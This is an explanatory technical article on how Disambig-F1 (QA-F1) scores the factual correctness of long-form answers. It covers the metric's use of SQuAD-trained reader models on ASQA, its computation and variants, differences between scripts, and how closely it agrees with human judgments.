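# Scoring the factual correctness of long-form answers with extractive reading-comprehension models

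## What does a reader-based score try to measure?

Anyone comparing language models that write long-form answers, of a paragraph or more, needs a way to tell how much of each answer is correct. A reader-based score tries to measure this automatically. An evaluator gives the long-form answer to a reader, a second, smaller model that answers questions by copying words out of a text. The evaluator then asks the reader questions with known short answers, such as names and dates, and measures how closely its replies match them. If the long-form answer contains the right facts, the reader should be able to find them. The best-known score of this kind is Disambig-F1, also called QA-F1, which *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) introduced together with a dataset of ambiguous questions.

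One of their examples is "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" France had two rulers that year. Charles X abdicated on 2 August, after the July Revolution, and Louis-Philippe took the throne a week later. A good answer names both men and explains the change, but it is hard to score because it can be worded in countless ways.

### Why word overlap falls short

For a long time, the usual way to score a paragraph automatically was to compare it with one written by a person. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) proposed a family of measures that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with human-written summaries. The aim was to save human labor, since even a simple manual evaluation of one large round of summaries would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE-L, the variant most common for long-form answers, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without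 gaps. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the human text gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the generated text gives precision. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the human text is the sentence "Charles X ruled France until the revolution of July 1830", and two models produce one sentence each.

| Generated sentence | Words in the shared series | ROUGE-L |
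|---|---|---|
| Louis XVI ruled France until the revolution of July 1830 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| In 1830 an uprising drove Charles X from the throne | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |

The higher-scoring sentence is false, since Louis XVI was guillotined in 1793. The true sentence loses most of its credit because it is worded differently. ROUGE-L gives a king's name the same weight as "of" and "the", so a wrong name in an otherwise matching sentence barely lowers the score. Similarly, in Lin's own example, "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman", even though it reverses killer and victim.

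Results on real data can be worse than this suggests. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) used ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-long answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Submitting each question repeated five times as its own answer scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, ahead of two published systems at 16.1 and 18.5. The paper's own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. But when people compared the system's answer with the human one, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and the rest were ties.

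Some of this failure is due to ELI5 itself. Its questions are open-ended ("What causes traffic?"), and Krishna and colleagues point out that Reddit users can read the existing answers and may try to add something different, which lowers the overlap between human answers. Two human answers to the same question have an average ROUGE-L of 16.9 in ELI5, compared with 49.6 in ASQA, where trained writers worked from the same facts. Word overlap is therefore more informative on ASQA, but it still cannot reliably distinguish between two fluent answers in the same style that give different facts. Stelmakh and colleagues added other measures for this reason.

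### From comprehension tests to machine readers

Another way to find out whether a text conveys a fact is to give it to someone and ask them, as teachers do. Researchers adopted this method early to evaluate automatic summaries. In *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992) tested people on condensed documents and concluded that a fairly simple program could produce extracts that let people perform as if they had read the original. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes a large evaluation of summarization systems that the U.S. government ran in 1998. One task rated a summary by whether it contained the answers to set questions. On the topic of prison overcrowding, for example, a summary had to name each facility that the source document reported as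 overcrowded. Mani and colleagues also noted that a single "ideal" summary is a problematic standard for comparison because many different abstracts could summarize the same document. In *Modelling Compression with Discourse Constraints*, Clarke and Lapata (2007) also used a question-answering task to check whether shortened documents were still understandable and informative.

Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, replaced the human test-taker with a model. Their questions came from the highlights that journalists had written for news articles. A program deleted one name at a time, leaving blanks such as "a goal from ____ secured all three points", and a trained model tried to fill each blank using only the summary under test. The score is the percentage of blanks the model filled correctly. On 204 documents,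 this score had a correlation of 0.608 with the Pyramid method, in which human annotators compare the content of summaries unit by unit. ROUGE-L had 0.599, so the gain was negligible. A better argument for the approach is that the new score measured something the ROUGE variants missed. It correlated only moderately with them (0.61 to 0.67), while they correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.94.

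A reader-based score tries to measure the information in a text, according to Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*. They argue that word-overlap measures match words that do not express the same information, and so end up comparing texts by topic. A question about who did what to whom should be answerable only if the text contains that information, in whatever wording, but this depends on the model that answers the questions.

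That model performs extractive reading comprehension. It takes a passage and a question and outputs a span, a stretch of text copied from the passage. The standard training material is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid workers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write questions in their own words, and highlight the answers in the text, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. One paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". To answer correctly, a model has to connect "under" with a cause. In a sample of 192 questions, 64% had a different sentence structure from the passage and 33% used synonyms, so a model that does well on SQuAD must be able to handle a good deal of rewording, which ROUGE cannot do.

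Copying has two further advantages for scoring. Short spans are easier to mark than free text, as Rajpurkar and colleagues noted. An extractive reader also cannot supply a name from its training that is missing from the passage, so it cannot answer "Louis-Philippe" if the long-form answer never mentions him.

The first version of SQuAD had a serious weakness for this purpose because every question had an answer in its passage. A model could do well by picking the span that seemed most closely related to the question, without checking that the passage gave it as the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Each question had to be on the topic of its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty" on whaling without naming it,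 and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A model asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" should abstain rather than answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

The systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimate the probability that the passage doesn't answer the question, and abstain if that probability exceeds a threshold. A model architecture that had reached 85.8 F1 on the old dataset reached only 66.3 on the new one. People scored 89.5 on the new dataset, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the planted ones.

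Abstention matters for scoring long-form answers because a generated paragraph often lacks the fact being checked. For example, an answer might name Charles X as the ruler and mention Louis-Philippe only as a king who fled France in 1848. If the question is who took the throne in August 1830, a reader that must always answer might well copy "Louis-Philippe", and the paragraph would get credit for something it does not state. A reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 can decline to answer. Deutsch and colleagues chose the dataset for their summary metric, QAEval, for the same reason, since a summary nearly always omits some of what the questions cover.

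### Where the questions come from

QAEval used a model to write its questions from a human reference summary. ASQA kept the automatic reader but used questions written by people, taken from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), a dataset built from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of these were ambiguous, often in ways that are hard to notice before looking up the answer. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" could refer to the film's London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. In a sample of 100 items, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear event, as in this example (39%). Others included unclear properties, such as whether an episode count includes a special (27%), and names that two people share (23%).

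For each question, workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. They then wrote a disambiguated question for each answer, changing the original just enough to make that answer the only correct one. For the French example, they wrote one question for the part of 1830 before the abdication and one for the part after it. Workers could also list several accepted forms of an answer, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan".

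Finding every interpretation of a question is difficult. When two workers annotated the same question independently, their answers agreed at only 60.8 F1. For the development and test questions, a third worker then reviewed both lists, and agreement with the researchers reached 89.0 F1 on a sample of 50 reviews. The training questions had a single annotator and no review. A reader-based score can only be as complete as these lists, so the review is important.

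Stelmakh and colleagues began with the 7,207 questions that at least one AmbigQA worker marked as ambiguous. Some had up to 46 interpretations, too many for one readable paragraph, so they dropped the 417 questions with more than six. They excluded another 474 because their own writers doubted the disambiguations. That left 6,316 questions, each with two to six disambiguated versions. They used 4,353 of these questions for training, 948 for development and 1,015 for testing.

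They then hired and trained 27 native English speakers to write the long-form answers, one for each training question and two for each of the others. The writers saw the disambiguated questions, the short answers and related Wikipedia passages. They were told to include every short answer in a suitable context, explain why the question was ambiguous, write fluently and rely on Wikipedia. Answers took about 15 minutes to write and averaged 64.8 words. The writing software also warned the writers if their paragraph didn't contain a short answer word for word, though they could override the warning if they had used an equivalent form, such as "4 seasons" for "four seasons". The human paragraphs therefore contain unusually many exact matches, which inflates their scores on any metric that looks for the listed strings.

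The reader-based score for a model's answer is computed from only the disambiguated questions and their short answers, not these paragraphs. Earlier summary metrics took their questions from a reference text, so those questions reflected one writer's choice of what to include. The ASQA questions instead represent what someone typing the original query might have wanted to know. Stelmakh and colleagues accordingly define a correct answer as one that should enable a person who reads it to answer each interpretation of the question.

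It is less certain how much the human questions improve the measurement. Deutsch and colleagues examined QAEval part by part and identified two bottlenecks, the reader and the step that decides whether its reply matches the known answer. Questions about noun phrases already covered 91% of the content that Pyramid annotators had marked. ASQA's score still depends on both the reader and the matching step.

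The reliance on human-written questions also limits where the method can be used. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out that the method requires a list of disambiguated questions and answers, which does not exist for many questions. The method suits questions about who, when and how many, but such a list would be hard to draw up for a question like "What causes traffic?"

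### Recall and precision

Recall and precision apply to facts as well as to words. For a long-form answer, recall is the share of the needed facts it contains, and precision is the share of its statements that are true. If a paragraph names Charles X, Louis-Philippe and Napoleon II as the rulers of France in 1830, and gives the right dates for the first two, it has full recall but lower precision, because Napoleon II did not rule that year.

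Disambig-F1 is designed to measure recall, despite the "F1" in its name, which refers to the comparison of each short reply with the known answer. The evaluator has questions for Charles X and Louis-Philippe but none about Napoleon II, so it doesn't test that claim. Stelmakh and colleagues warn of this and offer two partial remedies. They report ROUGE-L alongside the score, since surplus text lowers ROUGE-L, and they expect extra names to confuse the reader, which would lower Disambig-F1 indirectly. Neither remedy checks truth, because ROUGE-L penalizes digressions whether or not they are true, and correct extra names can confuse the reader as easily as invented ones. Checking precision directly means drawing questions from the generated text, as some metrics for summaries do.

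A score built for recall also favors longer answers. In the ASQA experiments, a system that returned one retrieved Wikipedia passage, 196.8 words long on average, scored 25.8 on Disambig-F1. A model that wrote its own 63-word answer from one such passage scored 21.2. In blind comparisons on 45 questions, the short answers did slightly better on judges' overall impression, with 41.1 points out of 100 against 37.8 for the passages.

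Disambig-F1 measures recall only for the facts on the list. Stelmakh and colleagues created their dataset partly because a bare list of answers would not explain why France had two rulers in 1830. The revolution explains the two names, and they note that the AmbigQA questions leave it out. An answer that explains the revolution can therefore receive the same Disambig-F1 as one that only gives both kings with their dates.

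## How is the score computed?

Suppose a model answers "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" with these two sentences:

> Charles X ruled France until the July Revolution forced him to abdicate in August 1830. Louis-Philippe I then became king.

The reference short answers to the two disambiguated questions are "Charles X" and "Louis-Philippe". Assume for now that neither has any other accepted form.

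### Extracting a reply

Stelmakh and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, as the reader. Their version had been further trained on SQuAD 2.0. The evaluator runs the reader once for each disambiguated question, giving it that question followed by the long-form answer, which takes the place of the Wikipedia paragraph in SQuAD. The input includes neither the original ambiguous question nor the reference short answers.

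RoBERTa splits this input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each token two scores, one for being the first token of the reply and one for being the last. Other software then turns these scores into a reply. The most common choice is the question-answering pipeline from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of language models. MindNLP's *question_answering*, a port of that pipeline to another framework, documents the procedure.

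The pipeline first rules out the tokens of the question, so that the reply can come only from the long-form answer. It then converts the start scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and does the same for the end scores. Each possible span gets the product of two of these probabilities:

span score = P(start at its first token) × P(end at its last token)

A span cannot end before it starts, and it cannot exceed a maximum length. The pipeline picks the span with the highest score.

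Suppose that, for the question about the second ruler, the reader gives "Louis" a start probability of 0.90, "Philippe" an end probability of 0.35, and "I" an end probability of 0.55. The span "Louis-Philippe" scores 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.32 and "Louis-Philippe I" scores 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.50, so the reader returns "Louis-Philippe I". A person would accept either reply, but the two will get different marks.

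A reader can process only a limited amount of text at once, by default a window of 384 tokens in this pipeline. The window includes the question, which leaves room for roughly 270 words of English. The pipeline splits a longer answer into several windows and compares the best spans from each. Neighboring windows share 128 tokens so that a span cut off at the edge of one window appears whole in another, as the Hugging Face course video *inside the question answering pipeline (tensorflow)* explains. The human-written answers in ASQA easily fit into one window, but a 500-word answer from a current chatbot needs about three.

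### When the reader abstains

The input begins with a special token that belongs to neither the question nor the answer. During training on SQuAD 2.0, the model learns to point to this token when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Its start and end probabilities therefore give a score for abstaining:

no-answer score = P(start at the special token) × P(end at the special token)

If the evaluator allows abstention, the pipeline adds an empty reply with the no-answer score to the candidate spans and returns the highest-scoring candidate. In the French example, start and end probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05 for the special token would give a no-answer score of 0.003, far below the 0.50 for "Louis-Philippe I".

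Under this rule, the reader can select a span even when its score is low. For example, a span that scores 0.04 is selected if the no-answer score is 0.03. Conversely, the no-answer score is compared with one span at a time, so a reader that divides its probability among several overlapping versions of the right name is more likely to abstain than one that concentrates it on a single version. When an answer fills several windows, the pipeline keeps the lowest no-answer score among them. Otherwise, a fact found in the first window could be rejected because the second window doesn't contain it.

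Hugging Face's example scripts for training and testing readers use a slightly different version of the rule. They add the raw start and end scores instead of multiplying probabilities, and they include an adjustable threshold. The rule, as described in Lightning Flash, another library that uses it, is to choose the empty reply if the best span scores less than the no-answer score minus the threshold, so a higher threshold makes abstention rarer. The default is 0, according to the code of PaddleNLP, another library that copies this step. With a threshold of 0, adding scores and multiplying probabilities lead to the same decision within a single window.

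The best threshold depends on the reader and the text. The *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* can search for the value that gives the highest score on a labeled dataset. The pipeline offers no such adjustment, so a reader used through it depends on its training on Wikipedia paragraphs, even though it is now applied to text from a language model.

In SQuAD 2.0, an empty reply earns full marks when the passage has no answer. In Disambig-F1, an empty reply always scores zero, because every disambiguated question has a reference short answer and an empty reply shares no words with it. For the same reader, allowing abstention can therefore lower the score but can't raise it, so scores aren't comparable if one evaluator allowed abstention and another didn't.

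### Comparing the reply with the reference

The evaluator now has two short strings for each question. Before comparing them, the script normalizes both in the way that the official SQuAD script does, in this order:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce any run of spaces to one space and trim the ends.

For example, "The July Revolution." becomes "july revolution". The second step deletes hyphens without adding a space, so "Louis-Philippe" becomes "louisphilippe", which does not match "Louis Philippe".

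The script then splits each string at the spaces and counts the words they share. If *c* is the number of shared words, *p* the number of words in the reply and *r* the number in the reference, then

precision = c / p

recall = c / r

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (p + r)

Token F1 counts whole words here, not the word parts that RoBERTa processes. Word order doesn't affect the score. If a word is repeated, its number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the two strings, so the reply "New York, New York" shares two words with the reference "New York" and scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67.

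In the French example, the first reply is "Charles X", which matches its reference exactly and scores 1. Normalization turns the second reply into "louisphilippe i" and its reference into "louisphilippe". They share one word, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and token F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 2/3. If normalization had replaced the hyphen with a space, the reply would have scored 0.8.

Many questions have several accepted answers, called aliases. The script compares the reply with each alias separately and keeps the highest F1. For a question about the original artist of the 1964 song "The Sound of Silence", ASQA lists the aliases "Simon & Garfunkel", "Paul Simon and Art Garfunkel", "Art Garfunkel" and "Paul Simon". The reply "Paul Simon" scores 0.5, 0.57, 0 and 1 against these, in that order, so it gets 1. In the French example, adding the alias "Louis-Philippe I" would raise the second F1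 from 2/3 to 1.

### From single replies to a dataset score

Stelmakh and colleagues average twice, first over the disambiguated versions of one question and then over all the original questions:

Disambig-F1 = (1/N) Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ F1ₖᵢ

Here N is the number of ambiguous questions in the dataset, nₖ is the number of disambiguated versions of question k, and F1ₖᵢ is the token F1 for version i of that question, computed against the best-matching answer alias. The French question scores (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

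Disambig-F1 averages first over the interpretations of each question and then over the questions, so every original question has the same weight. Suppose a model answers both interpretations of one question correctly and all six interpretations of another incorrectly. Disambig-F1 is 0.5, while a simple average over the eight interpretations would be 0.25. Each interpretation therefore counts three times as much in a question with two interpretations as in a question with six.

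### Adding ROUGE-L

Stelmakh and colleagues combined Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L in an overall score that they call DR, for Disambiguation-ROUGE:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

ROUGE-L compares the long-form answer with each of the two human-written answers, and the higher F1 is kept. The texts are first lowercased and their words reduced to stems, so that "ruled" matches "rules". If the French answer has a ROUGE-L of 0.40, its DR is √(0.83 × 0.40) = 0.58. If the reader had abstained on the second question, Disambig-F1 would have been 0.5 and DR 0.45.

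ASQA's overall score, DR, is the geometric mean of ROUGE-L and Disambig-F1, chosen to penalize systems that do well on one measure at the expense of the other. With an ordinary average, a system with 70 and 10 points would tie with one that has 40 on both. The geometric mean gives the first system 26 and the second 40. The weakest baseline in the ASQA experiments, which repeated the ambiguous question eight times, scored 15.3 on ROUGE-L and 0.2 on Disambig-F1. An ordinary average would have given it almost 8 points, but its DR was 1.5.

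DR can also rank two systems in the opposite order from Disambig-F1. The retrieved Wikipedia passages had a higher Disambig-F1 than the short answers that a model wrote from one passage. But the short answers scored 40.3 on ROUGE-L, against 30.5 for the passages, which gave them a higher DR (29.2 against 28.1).

Human answers to the same ASQA question have an average ROUGE-L of only about 50 with each other, so DR has a low practical maximum. An answer that gets every fact right and overlaps with the human answers as much as they do with each other scores √(100 × 50), or about 71. A DR well below 100 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that facts are missing, and readers of a results table need both components to see where a system lost points.

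The published DR values are geometric means of a system's average Disambig-F1 and average ROUGE-L over the dataset. Suppose a dataset has two questions, both answers have a ROUGE-L of 0.4, and one has a Disambig-F1 of 1 and the other 0. DR for the dataset is √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45. Computing DR for each question and then averaging gives 0.32. This second method can never give a higher result than the first, so anyone who uses it will tend to underrate a system relative to published results.

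### Exact-match variants

Other measures use the same questions and references but require an exact match. Stelmakh and colleagues reported one of them, STR-EM, alongside Disambig-F1. Two more appear in evaluation code for ALCE, a benchmark that *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced to test whether models can support their answers with sources. *run_eli5_eval.py*, an adapted copy of that code, computes all of them and calls Disambig-F1 "QA-F1".

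**QA-EM** scores each of the reader's replies 1 if it exactly matches one of the aliases after normalization, and 0 otherwise. The script averages these scores over the versions of each question and then over the questions, as it does for QA-F1.

**QA-Hit** is the share of original questions for which every reply matches exactly. A question becomes much less likely to count as a hit as its number of interpretations grows. If each reply had an independent 80% chance of matching, a question with two interpretations would count as a hit 64% of the time, and a question with six would count 26% of the time.

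**STR-EM** uses string matching instead of a reader. The script normalizes the whole long-form answer and checks whether it contains any of the aliases as an unbroken string of characters. The score is the share of disambiguated questions with a match, again averaged within each original question first and then across questions.

The French example gets a different mark on each of these measures:

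| Measure | First ruler | Second ruler | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-F1 (Disambig-F1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| QA-EM | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| QA-Hit | | | 0 |
| STR-EM | 1 | 1 | 1 |

STR-EM gives full credit because "louisphilippe" occurs in the normalized text, regardless of what follows it. QA-EM gives no credit for the second ruler because the reader copied one extra word. The QA-F1 score is between the two. For the same replies, QA-F1 is never lower than QA-EM, since an exact match has a token F1 of 1 and any other reply scores at least 0.

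STR-EM and Disambig-F1 are meant to measure the same thing, so Stelmakh and colleagues included only one of them in DR. They described Disambig-F1, which uses a reader model, as the more principled of the two. Values on the two scales are not interchangeable, since the retrieved Wikipedia passages scored 45.0 on STR-EM and 25.8 on Disambig-F1.

### How the scripts differ

Published scores with the same name can come from different software. Stelmakh and colleagues used Hugging Face's training and evaluation scripts for their reader, while the ALCE-derived code uses Hugging Face's pipeline. The next table compares the default settings of these two approaches with the settings in *run_eli5_eval.py*.

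| Setting | Hugging Face example scripts | ALCE-derived script, using the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 384 tokens | 384 tokens |
| Overlap between windows | 128 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Longest possible reply | 30 tokens | 15 tokens |
| Abstention | off unless the user turns it on | off by default, but the script turns it on |

The values for the example scripts come from Lightning Flash and PaddleNLP, which reproduce them. ASQA's published scores probably used similar settings, with abstention on, since the reader's training data included unanswerable questions. The limit on reply length should seldom matter, because the short answers in AmbigQA average 2.4 words and even a full date or a long title usually fits into 15 tokens.

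The choice of reader may matter more. *run_eli5_eval.py* loads a RoBERTa model called "roberta-large-squad", but the name does not show whether it was trained on SQuAD 2.0 or the original SQuAD. A reader trained only on the original's answerable questions has not been trained to point to the special token, so turning on abstention would do little. Two evaluators who both report "RoBERTa trained on SQuAD" may therefore be using readers that behave differently when a fact is missing.

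The ALCE-derived code also edits the long-form answer before scoring it. It removes citation markers because the reading-comprehension model might otherwise extract one along with the short answer. For example, "Charles X [1]" would become "charles x 1" after normalization and score 0.8 instead of 1. The code also discards everything after the first line break, which can remove most of an answer written as a list. It reports ROUGE-L and QA-F1 separately and doesn't compute DR.

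The recommended ASQA command in the README for ALCE's code includes an option that runs the reader model. But in the ALCE paper, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao and colleagues report exact-match recall (STR-EM) as "correctness" for ASQA. On that measure, GPT-4 scored 41.3 with five retrieved passages and 44.4 with twenty. Comparing these figures with Disambig-F1 scores from other papers would make GPT-4 look much better than it was.

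Evaluators have also changed DR. *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023) tests a method that prompts a model to identify a question's hidden assumptions before answering it. The paper replaces ROUGE-L F1 with ROUGE-L recall, on the grounds that ASQA doesn't list every valid interpretation. For "Who sings the song for stuck in the middle?", the system named songs by Tai Verdes and Boys Like Girls, which the references don't include. Unlike recall, ROUGE-L F1 penalizes this added text.

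This solves one problem, but it also means that DR no longer discourages long answers, as it did through ROUGE-L. Under the new definition, GPT-4's DR rose from 38.9 to 42.3 with their method. Disambig-F1 rose by only 0.4 points, from 34.7 to 35.1, while ROUGE-L recall rose by 7.4. If ROUGE-L recall had stayed the same, DR would have increased by about 0.2 points instead of 3.4. Almost all of the gain in DR therefore came from greater word overlap with the human answers, and the reading-comprehension model found hardly any more of the reference facts.

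## How closely do the scores agree with human judgments?

When Stelmakh and colleagues introduced Disambig-F1, they compared it with human judgment in a small study of 45 questions picked at random from ASQA's development set. They took six answers to each question, four from automatic systems and two written by people. One system, JPR@1, returned a single Wikipedia passage. The other three were versions of T5, a language model from Google, which wrote an answer from memory (T5-C), from one retrieved passage (T5-O-1) or from five (T5-O-5). One of the human answers was an ASQA reference answer. The writer of the other saw only the ambiguous question and had to find its interpretations and their answers alone.

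For each disambiguated question, judges decided whether the long-form answer contained the information needed to answer it correctly. Human disambiguation accuracy is the share of questions for which it did. The researchers themselves also compared the answers in pairs for comprehensiveness, fluency and overall impression. Nobody knew the source of an answer during either evaluation, although the JPR@1 passages may have been easy to recognize because they were about three times as long as the other answers.

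| Answers | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | Human accuracy | Disambig-F1 / human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-C | 33.5 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 0.88 |
| T5-O-1 | 40.3 | 21.2 | 25.7 | 0.82 |
| T5-O-5 | 43.0 | 26.4 | 28.0 | 0.94 |
| JPR@1 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 36.1 | 0.71 |
| People, ambiguous question only | 45.8 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 0.74 |
| People, reference answers | 49.4 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 0.82 |

The human judgments cover only the 45 questions. The automatic scores are averages over all 948 development questions, except the scores for people who saw only the ambiguous question, which cover the 200 questions they answered.

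### A correlation over six points

Across the six sets of answers, the Pearson correlation with human accuracy was 99.4 for Disambig-F1 and 72.4 for ROUGE-L, on a scale where 100 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Stelmakh and colleagues concluded that Disambig-F1 scores the answers too low but still ranks them correctly. However, it put T5-O-5 slightly ahead of JPR@1, while people put JPR@1 eight points ahead.

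A correlation over six points is weak evidence, especially when the points are so far apart. The reference answers are far more accurate than the rest, and T5-C, which had no source to draw on, is far less accurate. Any score that recognizes these extremes will have a high correlation, whatever it does with the systems in between. Recalculating the correlations from the averages above shows how much they depend on the extremes:

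| Answers included | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 99 | 72 |
| Without the reference answers | 98 | 50 |
| The four automatic systems | 95 | 3 |
| The three systems with retrieved text | 59 | −91 |

Three systems are too few to support a conclusion about either score. But they are the ones so close in accuracy that an evaluator would need a metric to tell them apart.

Disambig-F1 also had a correlation of 94.4 with human ratings of fluency, which it does not measure. The human answers were better than the automatic ones in every respect, so a measure that separates these two groups will correlate with all the other measures. STR-EM, the string-matching score, does about as well as the reading-comprehension model in this study. Its published averages have a correlation of 99 with human ratings of accuracy, and it ranks all six sets of answers in the same order as people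 did.

Researchers in machine translation have had the same problem even with much more data. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined a 2019 competition that typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings per system. One metric, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings over 22 English-to-German systems, but −0.01 after they removed two outliers. Correlations were also erratic over small groups of systems. For German to English, the word-overlap score BLEU had a correlation of 1 over the systems that people ranked second to fifth, but −1 over the top four.

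Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tested three metrics on 16 systems from one dataset and 25 from another, with 100 human-rated summaries per system. One was QAEval, a question-based metric that scores summaries with a reader model. All three agreed with people much less on pairs of systems with similar scores than on all pairs. For systems less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, the ROUGE ranking had almost no correlation with the human one. This is a serious limitation because recent summarization papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 points over earlier systems.

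### Scores that are too low by different amounts

Even the reference answers score only 77.4 on Disambig-F1, compared with 94.3 when people score them. These answers contain 98.4% of the short answers word for word, so unusual wording can explain little of the gap. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low scores to differences between ASQA and the reading-comprehension model's training data, and to distractors in each paragraph, which also contains the answers to the other disambiguated questions.

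Disambig-F1 is lower than human accuracy by a proportion that varies between systems, which makes it harder to correct for than a constant shortfall of, say, 18%. The ratio of Disambig-F1 to human accuracy ranges from 0.71 for JPR@1 to 0.94 for T5-O-5. This difference is why T5-O-5 ranks above JPR@1 on Disambig-F1 but below it on human accuracy. The reading-comprehension model apparently missed a much larger share of the answers that people found in JPR@1's passages.

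This is less certain because the automatic and human scores cover different sets of questions. The ratios divide an average over 948 questions by an average over 45, and those 45 may have been unusually easy for one system or hard for another. For a human accuracy of 36, the standard error over 45 questions can be as high as 7 points, so JPR@1's eight-point lead could be due to the choice of questions. T5-O-5's lead of 0.6 on Disambig-F1 is too small to mean anything. Using the whole development set for the automatic score is still reasonable. Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommend the same for summaries, where it cut the variance of the metric averages by about 99%. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) argues more generally that human ratings are noisy too, so repeating a study that found a high correlation could give a different result.

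Scoring all six sets of answers on the same 45 questions would remove this mismatch, though the sample would still be small.

### A simple model of the errors

A simple model shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the reader gives each fact either full credit or none, and let

- *p* be the true accuracy, the share of disambiguated questions that the long-form answers really do answer correctly
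- *s* be the share of those correct facts that get credit
- *f* be the rate of undue credit, the share of the remaining questions that get credit anyway.

The expected score is then

observed = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

p = (observed − f) / (s − f)

as long as *s* is greater than *f*. Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, large language models prompted to mark answers as correct or incorrect.

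Token F1 also gives partial credit, but the equations still hold if *s* and *f* stand for the average credit in each case.

With *s* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.05, the observed score is too high when the true accuracy is below 0.20 and too low when it is above. In the ASQA study, Disambig-F1 was lower than human accuracy even for T5-C, whose human accuracy was only 8.4. To the extent that the two question sets are comparable, wrong answers must therefore rarely have received credit. If *s* and *f* were the same for all six sets of answers, the scores for T5-C and the reference answers would imply that *s* is about 0.82 and *f* about 0.006. These rates predict a score of 21.5 for T5-O-1, close to the actual 21.2. The predictions are less accurate for JPR@1 (30.0, against an actual 25.8) and T5-O-5 (23.4, against 26.4). Either the rates differ between systems, or the 45 questions were unrepresentative.

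If the rates do differ, a less accurate system can get the higher score. Suppose *f* is 0.05 for both of these systems:

| System | True accuracy *p* | Credit for correct facts *s* | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.425 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.380 |

System B is right more often than System A but scores 4.5 points lower. When *f* is the same for both, the less accurate system scores higher if its percentage advantage in *s* − *f* exceeds the other's percentage advantage in accuracy. Here *s* − *f* is 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B, which gives A a 25% advantage, while B is only 10% more accurate. Testing more questions would only make the scores more likely to rank the two systems in the wrong order.

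### Estimating the error rates

An evaluator can estimate *s* and *f* from a sample of answers that people have labeled. To match the weighting in Disambig-F1, the evaluator should pick an original question at random and then one of its disambiguated versions. A person reads the long-form answer, without seeing the reader's reply, and decides whether it answers that version correctly. The average token F1 over the accepted cases estimates *s*, and the average over the rejected cases estimates *f*. If the token F1 scores add up to 80 over 100 accepted cases and to 5 over 100 rejected cases, the estimates are 0.80 and 0.05.

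These estimates are uncertain, and so is the corrected accuracy. In the notation used here, Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

[v + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

where *v* is the variance of the observed score, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of accepted and rejected cases. Even with a test set so large that *v* is negligible, 100 cases of each kind would leave a 95% margin of error of about 6 points for System A and 9 for System B. The margin for the difference between them would be about 11 points, more than twice the true difference of 5. Getting it down to 5 points would take roughly 950 labels per system.

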